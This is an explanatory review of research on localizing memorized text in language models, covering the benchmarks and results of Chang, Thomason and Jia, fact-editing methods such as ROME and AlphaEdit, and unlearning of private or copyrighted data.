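# Jesse Thomason's Findings on Locating Memorized Text and What They Imply for Model Editing, Unlearning and Auditing

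## What the experiments on locating memorized text found

Large language models learn by predicting text from very large collections of documents, and they memorize some of that text. Given the opening of a famous poem, a software licence or a company's mailing address, a model may continue it word for word. A memorized sequence is a passage that a model reproduces, exactly or nearly, when given its opening. Many memorized sequences are harmless, but some contain private details or copyrighted text, and a model's developer may need to remove one without retraining the whole model.

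An obvious plan is to find the part of the model that holds the passage and change only that part. Researchers call the first step localization, which means identifying the components responsible for a given behaviour, here reproducing the passage. By 2023, people had applied several localization methods to facts, skills and private data, but nobody had systematically tested whether the methods pick out the right components. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) tested this. Ting-Yun Chang, the first author, was a doctoral student advised by Jesse Thomason and Robin Jia at the University of Southern California. The paper came out as a preprint in November 2023, and the final version appeared in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

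### Neurons and what happens without them

All the models in the study are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Chang and colleagues studied only the feed-forward blocks, because earlier research had suggested that models store what they memorize mainly there.

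Inside a feed-forward block, the model first computes a list of numbers h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on from the text it has seen so far. Each number multiplies its own vector of weights, and the block adds up the results:

o = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + … = Σ hᵢvᵢ

The sum o is the block's output, which later layers use. A neuron is one term of this sum, made up of the number hᵢ and the weight vector vᵢ that it multiplies. The vector vᵢ stays fixed after training, while hᵢ changes with the text. If the opening of a certain poem makes hᵢ large, the model adds a large multiple of vᵢ to its working representation, which can make it more likely to predict the poem's next word.

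Setting hᵢ to zero removes its term from the sum and leaves the other terms in the block unchanged. Dropout of located neurons means doing this to a chosen set of neurons while the model runs, whereas dropout in training usually switches off neurons at random. The weights do not change, so the experimenter can switch the neurons back on and try another set.

The smallest of the four models, GPT2, has 124 million parameters and 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers. The largest, Pythia-6.9B, has 16,384 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 524,000 in all. GPT2-XL and Pythia-2.8B are between them in size. The two Pythia models come from EleutherAI, a research group that also publicly released the exact batches of text it trained them on.

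### Five ways to rank neurons

A localization method takes one passage and gives every neuron a score for its part in producing it. Chang and colleagues compared five.

Zero-Out sets a single neuron to zero, records how much worse the model then predicts the passage, and repeats this for every neuron. Activations scores each neuron by how active it is while the model processes the passage. Integrated Gradients, which other researchers had used to look for "knowledge neurons" behind particular facts, scales a layer's activations up from zero to their real values and adds up how strongly the probability P of the correct token responds to each neuron on the way. For one token, neuron i gets the score

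hᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αh)/∂hᵢ dα

and the method averages this over the tokens of the continuation.

Slimming and Hard Concrete come from network pruning, the practice of shrinking a network by cutting out what it can spare. Both freeze the model's weights and attach to each neuron an adjustable mask between 0 (off) and 1 (on). They then train all the masks together to minimize

(error on the memorized passage) + λ · (penalty for masks that stay on)

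where λ sets the balance. The error term protects the passage and the penalty pushes masks towards zero, so the neurons whose masks stay high are the ones the passage needs most. Slimming adjusts each mask directly, starting from 1. Hard Concrete treats the masks as random gates that tend to end up fully open or fully shut.

### Planting a sentence and looking for it

These methods are hard to test because nobody knows where a model stores a given passage. The INJ benchmark (for "injection") gets around this by putting a new sentence in a known place. Chang and colleagues took 156 sentences that define things new in 2021, too recent for the models to have learned about. For each sentence, they randomly chose 1% or 0.1% of the weight vectors vᵢ from across the model and trained only those vectors on the sentence. The neurons those vectors belong to are the correct answer. Each method then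 ranked the neurons in every layer, and the researchers measured recall, the share of the correct neurons that appeared near the top.

In Pythia-6.9B, when 0.1% of the vectors carry the sentence, about 520 of the 524,000 neurons are correct. Hard Concrete's top 0.1% of neurons included 46.4% of the correct ones, and its top 0.5% included 82.3%. Random selections of the same sizes would include 0.1% and 0.5%. All five methods did far better than chance, and Hard Concrete's recall passed 80% in three of the four models when it selected 0.5% of neurons. Repeating the test on GPT2 with 328 sentences, or with a new random choice of vectors, barely changed the results.

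These recall figures are impressive for a search, but recall does not count false alarms. A list of 0.5% of all neurons is five times as long as the list of correct ones, so even at 82.3% recall, only about one in six of the listed neurons is correct. Selecting a fixed share of neurons from each layer, as Chang and colleagues did, also raised recall. When they let the methods rank neurons across the whole model instead, the scores favoured the bottom layers, and Hard Concrete's recall on Pythia-6.9B fell from 82.3% to 55.8%.

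The authors acknowledge that INJ also assumes every trained vector is responsible for the new sentence, though the model may not need all of them. If some contribute nothing, a method gets a lower score for correctly leaving them out. This is less likely when fewer vectors are trained, and recall did rise when the authors cut the trained share from 1% to 0.1%, even though a random guess was then ten times less likely to be right.

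### Switching off a passage the model learned by itself

A sentence inserted into randomly chosen weights may not resemble one that a model memorized during ordinary training. The DEL benchmark (for "deletion") therefore tests naturally memorized text. It turns off the neurons that a method locates and judges the method by what the model can no longer do.

For the Pythia models, Chang and colleagues drew 102,400 sequences from the training data. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of each sequence and had it generate the next 48, always taking the most probable token. They kept a sequence only if the continuation was within 20 single-character changes of the original. Removing near-duplicates left 505 sequences per model. A similar search found fewer than ten for GPT2-XL, so they collected 105 by hand, including poems, Bible verses, web addresses, mailing addresses and the signs of the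 zodiac in order. They released the collections with their code.

Each test targets one memorized sequence. A method ranks the neurons, and the authors zero the top 0.1% or 0.5% in every layer except the lowest. They then measure accuracy, the share of tokens in the continuation that the model predicts correctly given the true text up to that point. They also measure accuracy on all the other memorized sequences, the negative examples, which should remain memorized. They check perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on 2,048 random passages.

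Here are the results for Pythia-6.9B with 0.5% of neurons off. Accuracy on the memorized sequences started at 99.7% and perplexity at 5.24.

| Method | Accuracy on the target (points) | Accuracy on other memorized sequences (points) | Perplexity on random text | Time to rank neurons for one sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 | +0.52 | about 1 minute |
| Slimming | −48.7 | −11.3 | +0.58 | about 12 seconds |
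| Integrated Gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 | +0.37 | about 43 minutes |
| Activations | −26.8 | −8.1 | +0.45 | about 0.3 seconds |
| Random choice | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.02 | |

Zero-Out is missing because it needs about 8.5 hours per sequence on this model, and the authors did not run it there.

The random row is the important control, because switching off a randomly chosen 0.5% of neurons does almost nothing. The large drops therefore come from the particular neurons the methods select. The drop is also several times larger for the target than for the other sequences, so those neurons have a special connection with the target, which is good evidence of localization.

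It is much weaker evidence of a clean removal. After Hard Concrete's dropout, the model still predicts about 42% of the target's tokens. Any competent model would guess some of those from the context, but they can't be told apart from remnants of the memory by accuracy alone. Accuracy also fell by an average of 14.7 points on some 500 other passages that nobody was trying to remove. Their continuations moved about 33 characters further from the originals, which average 167 characters.

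Chang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the pruning-based methods erase the target best and Integrated Gradients does the least damage to other sequences. Part of this difference comes from how much each method erases. When the amount is similar, neither Hard Concrete nor Integrated Gradients is clearly more specific to the target. On Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete with 0.1% of neurons turned off cut accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on other sequences. Integrated Gradients needed 0.5% for a similar effect, cutting accuracy by 32.3 points on the target and 4.9 on other sequences. On Pythia-2.8B, Integrated Gradients did less damage to other sequences than Hard Concrete (2.1 points against 3.7) for about the same erasure.

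Model size may also matter. All four methods that were run on both Pythia models did more damage to other memorized sequences in the larger model. For Hard Concrete, the loss rose from 10.5 to 14.7 points. The comparison covers only two models and two different sets of passages, so it is only weak evidence against the idea that larger models store memorized passages more separately.

### Why the pruning methods did better

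INJ and DEL produced much the same ranking, with Hard Concrete slightly ahead of Slimming, then Zero-Out and Integrated Gradients, then Activations. There were exceptions, such as Activations beating Integrated Gradients on Pythia-6.9B in the INJ test with 0.1% of vectors. But the pruning-based methods' lead over Integrated Gradients was statistically significant in nearly every comparison. Because INJ tests whether a method finds planted weights and DEL measures lost recitation, their agreement makes it less likely that the ranking is due to the design of either benchmark.

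The authors' explanation is that Slimming and Hard Concrete learn masks for many neurons at once, while the other methods judge each neuron separately. Zero-Out's results support this. Zero-Out directly measures the effect of removing a single neuron, but on GPT2-XL, dropping out its top 0.5% of neurons cut target accuracy by only 46.1 points, compared with 57.1 for Hard Concrete and 57.8 for Slimming. If two neurons can stand in for each other, removing either one changes little, so Zero-Out ranks both low, even though removing both would substantially reduce target accuracy.

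Both pruning methods are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and λ. The authors tuned these on five sequences set aside for each model. Using either method to find a single passage in an unfamiliar model would require similar tuning first.

### Related passages fall together

The average damage to other sequences hides which types of passage were affected. Chang and colleagues examined this in GPT2-XL, where they had sorted the passages by type. They located neurons for one passage with Hard Concrete, switched off the top 0.5%, and recorded the change for every other passage. Removing one mailing address also substantially damaged recall of other mailing addresses. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with one another. One small set of neurons mattered for both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. The other localization methods gave similar patterns.

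There are two possible explanations. The methods may be too crude to separate neurons specific to the target from those that serve a whole category. Or the model may use the same neurons for several related passages, in which case there is no separate set to find. The authors noticed web pages that collect famous quotations from different poems and books, and suggest that seeing these quotations together in training could have led the model to associate them. They leave open whether models share neurons among related sequences to the point where "perfect localization is not possible".

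The INJ benchmark cannot settle whether the confused passages share neurons, because nobody knows the correct neurons for passages a model learned in ordinary training, so the benchmark has no negative examples. The evidence seems to favour sharing, since methods that work very differently confuse the same passages. But all the methods score whole neurons in feed-forward blocks, and a search down to individual weights might find differences that they miss.

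The purpose also affects how much the confusion counts against a method. Chang and colleagues treated every other memorized sequence as something to preserve, however closely related, though they concede that this is debatable. A company removing one customer's address needs to keep the others, but a publisher that wants a whole book removed would not mind if removing one chapter also removed the rest.

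A memorized passage in GPT2-XL also seems to depend on a few neurons in each of many layers. Using scores from Integrated Gradients, the authors compared switching off 0.1% of the neurons in 47 layers, about 300 in total, with switching off the same number in a single layer. Spreading the dropout over the layers erased more of the target than concentrating it in any one layer, apart from the lowest, where dropout also badly damaged the other passages. With Zero-Out and Activations, switching off even five times as many neurons in one layer erased less than the spread-out dropout, again except near the bottom. The authors did not run this comparison for the two pruning methods, which would have needed new masks for every layer.

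### What the authors concluded, and what they left to others

All five methods can localize memorized text to some degree. The neurons they select matter far more to the target passage than randomly chosen neurons do, and more to the target than to other memorized passages, but none of the methods isolates a single sequence. These findings cover only feed-forward neurons, and attention, which the study did not examine, may hold part of the memory. The findings also depend on setting neurons to zero. Other interventions, such as replacing a neuron's activity with its average, could give different results.

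Chang and colleagues say little about applications. They write that localizing verbatim text helps with unlearning private or copyrighted data, and they mention earlier work by Xinwei Wu and colleagues, who used Integrated Gradients to find and erase private data in a model trained on Enron emails. They regard successful localization as the basis for such uses, but they did not test an unlearning method, and they use dropout in DEL only to measure localization. They also distinguish memorized text from factual knowledge. A memorized sequence is one long string, whereas a fact such as a country's capital can be worded in many ways. Their results therefore do not automatically apply to knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact.

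Thomason appears to have published nothing further on what the experiments imply for unlearning, editing or auditing. Chang's publication list has two later papers with Thomason and Jia. One is on the abilities of individual model components. The other, also written with Muru Zhang, is on why compressing a model makes it perform worse on some inputs. Georgia Tech's September 2026 announcement of Thomason's move there, *New Associate Professor Sees Research Becoming More Human-Centered*, describes a research programme on robots and language interfaces.

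The broader implications therefore come from other researchers, and their findings differ. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that editing weights other than those where localization methods place a fact can still change it. For memorized text, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, report that BalancedSubnet, a newer method that also learns a mask, can locate and remove it precisely. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses BalancedSubnet as a baseline and reports that it corrupts sequences outside the set chosen for removal, much as Hard Concrete did.

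## Changing a fact: whether finding it first helps

A language model can loosely be said to know a fact if it gives the right answer, such as completing "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Facts go out of date, and retraining a model to change one is very expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to change a single answer by adjusting a few weights. Many of their methods start by finding the part of the model that produces the answer. Whether this helps depends on how researchers search and what they want from the edit.

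### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a search method, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), an editing method.

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt. The first run is normal, and the researcher saves every internal state. The second adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject. In an example from Hase and Bansal, this cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The third run keeps the noise but restores one saved state, at one token and one layer. The effect of that state is

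P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

A large effect means the restored state carries much of the information the model needs to produce its answer. Repeating the third run for each token and layer produces a map of the states that matter for that answer.

Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT2-XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the effect of feed-forward blocks peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

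ROME changes one of these blocks. The block's output is the sum of the terms hᵢvᵢ, which equals Wk, where W is the matrix whose columns are the vectors vᵢ and k is the list of numbers hᵢ. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which the key k identifies the subject and the value Wk carries information about that subject.

To get the key for the Space Needle, k\*, ROME runs the model on the name after various short random texts and averages the results. It then uses gradients to search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject stays a tower. Finally, ROME replaces W with

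Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarizes the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small if k has little in common with k\*. Of all the changes to W that produce v\*, this one has the smallest total squared error on the associations already in the memory. It is "rank-one" because every column of W changes in the same direction, Λ, though by different amounts.

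The ROME paper introduced CounterFact, a dataset of false statements used to test the method. An edit succeeds if the model then assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Neighbouring facts are about similar subjects for which the old answer is true and should stay. For the Space Needle, these would be facts about other places in Seattle. Here are some of the results for GPT2-XL.

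| Method | New answer preferred (%) | Same, with paraphrased prompts (%) | Neighbouring facts still right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning also teaches the model the new answer, but the change either spreads to neighbouring facts or doesn't carry over to paraphrases. The knowledge-neuron method, which selects neurons with Integrated Gradients, hardly changes the answers.

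ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A model that now places the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's famous landmark. Two later methods handle many facts, and Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, describe both. MEMIT solves for a whole batch of keys and values and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit, which researchers have also tried for deleting personal data, adds protection for other knowledge. It collects keys K₀ for facts that should stay the same and builds a projection P that sends all of them to zero. Since every change to W has the form ΔP,

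(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the outputs for those keys stay the same however large Δ is. The guarantee covers only the sample of keys in K₀, and it also depends on the method finding the right key for the subject.

### Whether tracing picks the right layer

ROME's success seemed to confirm causal tracing. Meng and colleagues had tried edits at different layers and tokens, and on average edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, the same location that causal tracing had identified.

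Hase and Bansal tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. Tracing places many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. If location matters, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing places that fact. The researchers edited each fact at nine layers and scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

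At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse where the tracing effect was stronger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from failures at the last layer. But the result also held for paraphrases and neighbouring facts, on GPT2-XL, on a second dataset, and with fine-tuning in place of ROME. Across all the editing methods and tasks compared, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

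The one partial exception is a task called Fact Forcing, which imitates causal tracing. The editor adds noise to the subject and changes the weights so that the model gives the right answer anyway. Here, at least for edits by fine-tuning, tracing is related to success and explains about 3% more of the variance in it. The choice of layer still matters far more, and an editor would do better to ignore the trace and always use an early-to-middle layer. Fact Forcing also has little practical use. Tracing was no real help in erasing a fact, the task for which knowing the fact's location might seem most valuable.

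### Why a successful edit does not show where the fact was

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running representation, so a strong change at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Hase and Bansal suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at layer 6 can therefore succeed even if the model recalls the old fact at layer 18. Its success shows that layer 6 can control the answer, but not that the old answer came from there.

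This partly fits Meng and colleagues' earlier conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. But it counts against using a causal trace to choose the layer for a particular fact. Tracing still seems to pick out the right token, since ROME works best at the end of the subject's name.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested the inference more directly, though on truthfulness instead of single facts. Wang and Veitch used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that make up its attention layers). An earlier method picked the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones, then shifted that activity to make the model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, shifting the chosen heads worked clearly better than shifting random sets of 16, which looks like good evidence of localization.

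They then replaced the simple shift with the best edit that training could find for a given set of heads. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as training across all the heads, but editing random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five matched the full training, and none of the five had stood out in the original search. The earlier advantage of the chosen heads had come largely from using a weak edit. The chosen heads kept a slight lead on multiple-choice scores, so they may not be completely ordinary.

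An optimizer with enough freedom can produce the desired behaviour by changing any of many places in a model, so its success tells us little about any one of them. Chang and colleagues therefore used dropout to test localization in the DEL benchmark, because dropout can only remove a neuron's contribution, while a gradient-based edit can add something new. If switching off a few neurons destroys a memorized passage, those neurons must have been contributing to it.

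Their study does not refute ROME, since they tested only word-for-word memorization, not knowledge of facts. The overlap they found between the neurons for related passages also does not directly apply to ROME, which adjusts a whole matrix according to a pattern of activity rather than selecting neurons. Two facts could therefore use the same neurons and still be edited separately if their patterns differ enough.

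### A search that did help

The best evidence for localization comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, and found that editing the components it selects often worked no better than updating the whole model. They think this is because tracing the output tends to select components that turn knowledge into an answer, so they looked instead for the earlier feed-forward layers that retrieve the fact.

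One of their datasets lists 1,567 athletes and the sport each plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal activity, and chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport, while also training on other facts and general text to limit the damage. For comparison, they fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing or at random, and the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random selections contained equal numbers of parameters. The models were Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and the main results are averages over the three.

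The differences appeared when the question format changed. On multiple-choice questions, the lookup edits beat the other localization methods by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport. The edited models were also retrained on the true sports of half the athletes. This brought back as much as 63% of the old information about the other half after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. Classifiers could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited with causal tracing, so those edits had mostly hidden the old knowledge.

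Lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice and paraphrased questions from CounterFact. But when the task was to make the model say that every player of one sport plays golf, most of the methods performed about equally well. The relearning comparison was informative only for the athlete edits, because in the other tasks the old answers came back too easily or hardly at all. Finding the lookup layers took manual analysis. The edits used fine-tuning, so the same gains may not appear with ROME.

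This result is compatible with those of Hase and Bansal, who tested a different search method and did not include multiple-choice questions or relearning. It also avoids the weakness Wang and Veitch identified, because Guo and colleagues compared their chosen layers with random ones under the same editing procedure. Editing in a good location may not be necessary to change an answer, but it seems to help the change hold up when someone asks in another way.

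### How the methods hold up in 2026

Recent evaluations are much less favourable to ROME and its successors than the original results, especially after many edits. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) asked edited models to write out their answers and used another model to judge the meaning. With ROME, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave the new answer for 36% of facts when they were edited one at a time, but for only 1% after a sequence of edits. With AlphaEdit, the corresponding figures were 43% and 46%. They were 85% and 90% with SCR, a simple retrieval method that finds the new fact in an external store and leaves the weights alone, though retrieval makes each answer slower.

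AlphaEdit scored 8% on leaving unrelated answers alone after the sequence of edits, but the unedited model scored only 15.5% on the same measure. AlphaEdit's more serious weakness is using the new fact. It scored under 8% on questions that required reasoning from an edit or reversing it, while SCR scored about 45%.

Ren and colleagues hypothesize that repeated edits do damage because some directions in a model's internal representation normally carry very little signal. A small change along one of these directions can be huge relative to the usual signal, and the changes may add up. Further experiments could disprove this hypothesis.

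AlphaEdit worked as reported under its original conditions. When Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 edits to each of the three models in the original study, the new CounterFact answer was more probable than the old one about 99% of the time. At 5,000 edits, this fell to about 49%, roughly chance. GPT-J had recovered to 98% by 10,000 edits, which they can't explain. The method largely failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, whose internal designs differ from those it was built for. Generated text was also incoherent after editing, even where the probability scores were excellent, but Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out a fault in the released code.

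*ALOE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports similar problems. Two Llama models lost almost all their ROME and MEMIT edits over long sequences of edits. The edits survived on Qwen3-8B, but ROME badly disturbed other facts there. None of this shows that the methods edited the wrong layers, since even well-placed edits could do harm when a model receives thousands of them.

### What an editor should check

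Someone who has edited a model to place the Space Needle in Paris should ask about it in several ways, including multiple-choice questions and questions that depend on the answer, such as which country it is in. The model should write its answers out in full, because a higher probability for "Paris" does not guarantee a coherent answer. It should also still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. Meng and colleagues found that randomly chosen unrelated facts are a weaker test, because an edit is most likely to spread to similar subjects. If the model will receive many edits, these checks need repeating after the last one.

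Anyone who edits a fact and also wants to claim that it was stored in a particular layer should make the same edit elsewhere, including at random locations with the same number of adjustable weights. If those edits work equally well, the original edit may still be useful, but its success is no evidence that the search found the fact.

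## Deleting a private or copyrighted passage

Suppose a language model outputs a person's email address when given their name, and the person asks the developer to remove it. An edit could make the model give a different address, but the developer wants the model to have no address for that person. Ideally, the model would end up as if it had never been trained on the address, but retraining it from scratch without the address is usually too expensive. Unlearning instead changes the trained model so that it loses specified data, called the forget set, while keeping other data, called the retain set.

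The developer could switch off the neurons that a localization method finds, retrain only the region that seems to hold the address, or retrain the whole model to stop outputting it. A developer who expects deletion requests could also train the model from the start in a way that makes deletion easier.

### Switching off the located neurons

A developer can easily make dropout permanent, because setting a neuron's weight vector vᵢ to zero has the same effect as setting its activity hᵢ to zero on every input. The DEL results for Pythia-6.9B give an idea of the side effects. In Chang and colleagues' tests, these two settings erased about the same amount and did similar damage to other sequences.

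| | Hard Concrete, 0.1% of neurons off | Integrated Gradients, 0.5% of neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the target (points) | −29.2 | −32.3 |
| Accuracy on other memorized sequences (points) | −3.8 | −4.9 |
| Extra character errors in the target | 58.5 | 57.8 |
| Extra character errors in other sequences | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Perplexity on random text | +0.16 | +0.37 |
| Time to rank neurons for one sequence | about 1 minute | about 43 minutes |

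Hard Concrete gets this result with about 500 neurons, compared with about 2,500 for Integrated Gradients.

Speed matters if many people ask for deletion. At these rates, ranking neurons for 500 passages on one graphics processor would take about 8 hours with Hard Concrete, 15 days with Integrated Gradients, and almost six months with Zero-Out, which takes 8.5 hours per passage. But Chang and colleagues tested one removal at a time, so their results don't show how the damage would add up over 500 removals.

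Either setting also leaves most of the passage in place. After Hard Concrete's dropout, the model still predicts about 34 of the 48 tokens correctly. Partial erasure could be enough if the errors fall in an email address, since one wrong character makes the address unusable. But the averages don't show where the errors fall, and someone who knows the person's name and employer could often repair a damaged address.

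The effects of deletion also seem to depend on the kind of text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) used Chang and colleagues' code to run Hard Concrete and Integrated Gradients on small models they had trained themselves. The training data contained 20,000 short stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times, often enough for the model to memorize them. In a second version, the researchers attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. Both methods removed some of the memorized text in both versions, but removing ordinary stories harmed the model's general predictions more than removing random strings did. Integrated Gradients was highly effective on the random strings and less so on the ordinary stories.

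The researchers' explanation is that a model memorizes natural text partly with the same components it uses for language in general. They proved a version of this for a simplified two-layer linear network. Suppose that memorizing a passage requires a change Δ in the network's output. Storing the change in a separate direction adds ‖Δ‖² to the total squared size of the weights. Spreading it evenly over k directions already in use and one new one adds only about

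‖Δ‖² / (k + 1)

plus a term that is small if the existing weights are small. Training in this network settles on the smallest weights that fit the data, so it does not choose the separate direction. Real transformers need not behave this way, but the proof fits the experiments.

If the pattern holds in larger models, dropout should work better on a driver's licence number, which is close to a random string, than on a page of a novel. An email address probably falls in between, since many addresses contain a name.

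### Retraining only a located region

Most unlearning methods leave every neuron on and train the model further to make it less likely to produce the forget set. This can damage other knowledge, so several methods try to limit the damage by changing only the weights that seem to store the forget set.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps. They used TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, and tried to remove 10% of it from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Three localization methods, Activations, MemFlex and WAGLE, each selected 10% of the weight vectors vᵢ. MemFlex and WAGLE use gradients to find weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. They then trained only the selected vectors with NPO (negative preference optimization), which treats the forget-set answers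 as bad examples and makes them less likely than they were in the original model. For comparison, they trained random selections of the same size.

Stronger unlearning usually forgets more but retains less, so a comparison at one arbitrary strength can mislead. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the weights before and after unlearning:

(1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

They measured forgetting and retention as α rose from 0 to 1, and took the area under the resulting curve as the score. Random regions scored 0.529 on the Llama model and 0.582 on the OLMo model, while the best localization methods scored 0.525 and 0.542. The Llama gap is no larger than the variation between random selections, but the OLMo gap is much larger than that variation. Using random regions also made each model forget more by the time its general usefulness had dropped to 95% of its original level.

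WAGLE did slightly better in three further tests on the Llama model. Its area was marginally larger than random selection's in two of them, but it was still worse on the second measure in all three.

These results could simply mean that the methods located the data poorly. Activations was the weakest of the five methods in the 2023 study, and Lee and colleagues did not test Hard Concrete or Slimming. To address this, they created an oracle region, a set of weights known to hold the target data because they had confined it there. They trained a model on the retain set alone, then trained a random 10% of its vectors on the forget set while freezing everything else. They then compared unlearning in those vectors with unlearning in a different random 10%.

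Knowing the location made no detectable difference. Lee and colleagues tried four unlearning objectives on both models, with five random choices of regions each. Every p-value was above 0.3, and the average areas never differed by more than 0.007. Five repetitions could miss a small advantage, but there is little sign of an advantage large enough to justify a difficult search.

The unlearning objectives act only on the model's final output, which may have been too indirect. To check, Lee and colleagues trained each region of the Llama model to reproduce the feed-forward outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set. The random region could do this about as well as the oracle region. This resembles what Hase and Bansal found for editing, where a change in one layer can override what the others contribute.

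### Retraining without restriction

If the location makes no difference, the developer may as well let every weight change. SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO that does not need a copy of the original model for comparison, works this way. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested how well SimNPO makes a model forget and which weights it changes.

The researchers continued training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own 5%, chosen at random from most of the model's weights. Training on a group's details could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set. The researchers then kept only details that the model had memorized,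 giving 100 people to forget and 100 to retain for each type of detail.

Localization precision measures how well the weights an unlearning method changes match the weights known to hold the data. Boglioni and colleagues gave each weight a score for how much, or in what direction, unlearning changed it. Precision is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several scores and reported the one most favourable to each method.

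They also tested AlphaEdit, MemFlex and their own method, OracleGrad, which is given the true location of the memorized text. OracleGrad changes only the forget groups' weights, to make the forget set less likely and the retain set more likely. Here are the results for email addresses in the 1B model.

| Method | Tokens of forget-set answers still right (%) | Tokens of retain-set answers right (%) | Localization precision |
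|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 |

SimNPO makes the model forget most of the addresses while keeping the retain set, but it changes the weights that hold the addresses barely more than other weights. An unlearning method can therefore greatly improve a model's answers without targeting the right weights.

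But SimNPO also lowered the 7B model's scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of detail being removed. OracleGrad never lowered them by more than 1.5 points. A developer probably wouldn't accept a 25-point loss to remove a hundred addresses, though gentler settings might reduce the loss.

The test is also easier than many real requests. The forget and retain sets always covered different types of detail, because some methods did poorly when both covered the same type. A developer who has to delete one email address and keep others would face the harder case, in which both are the same type.

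AlphaEdit adds protection for other knowledge, but here it still lost much of the retain set while leaving most of the forget set in place. Stronger settings reduced both almost equally. Boglioni and colleagues attribute this to the shared question format, which produces similar internal activity for both sets.

They also tested for resurfacing, the return of supposedly removed data, by training the models further on other invented people's details and then querying the models repeatedly. Models treated with AlphaEdit or MemFlex leaked a large part of the email addresses in the forget set. Those treated with SimNPO leaked less, and those treated with OracleGrad leaked least. AlphaEdit's result is unsurprising because it had removed so little before the further training.

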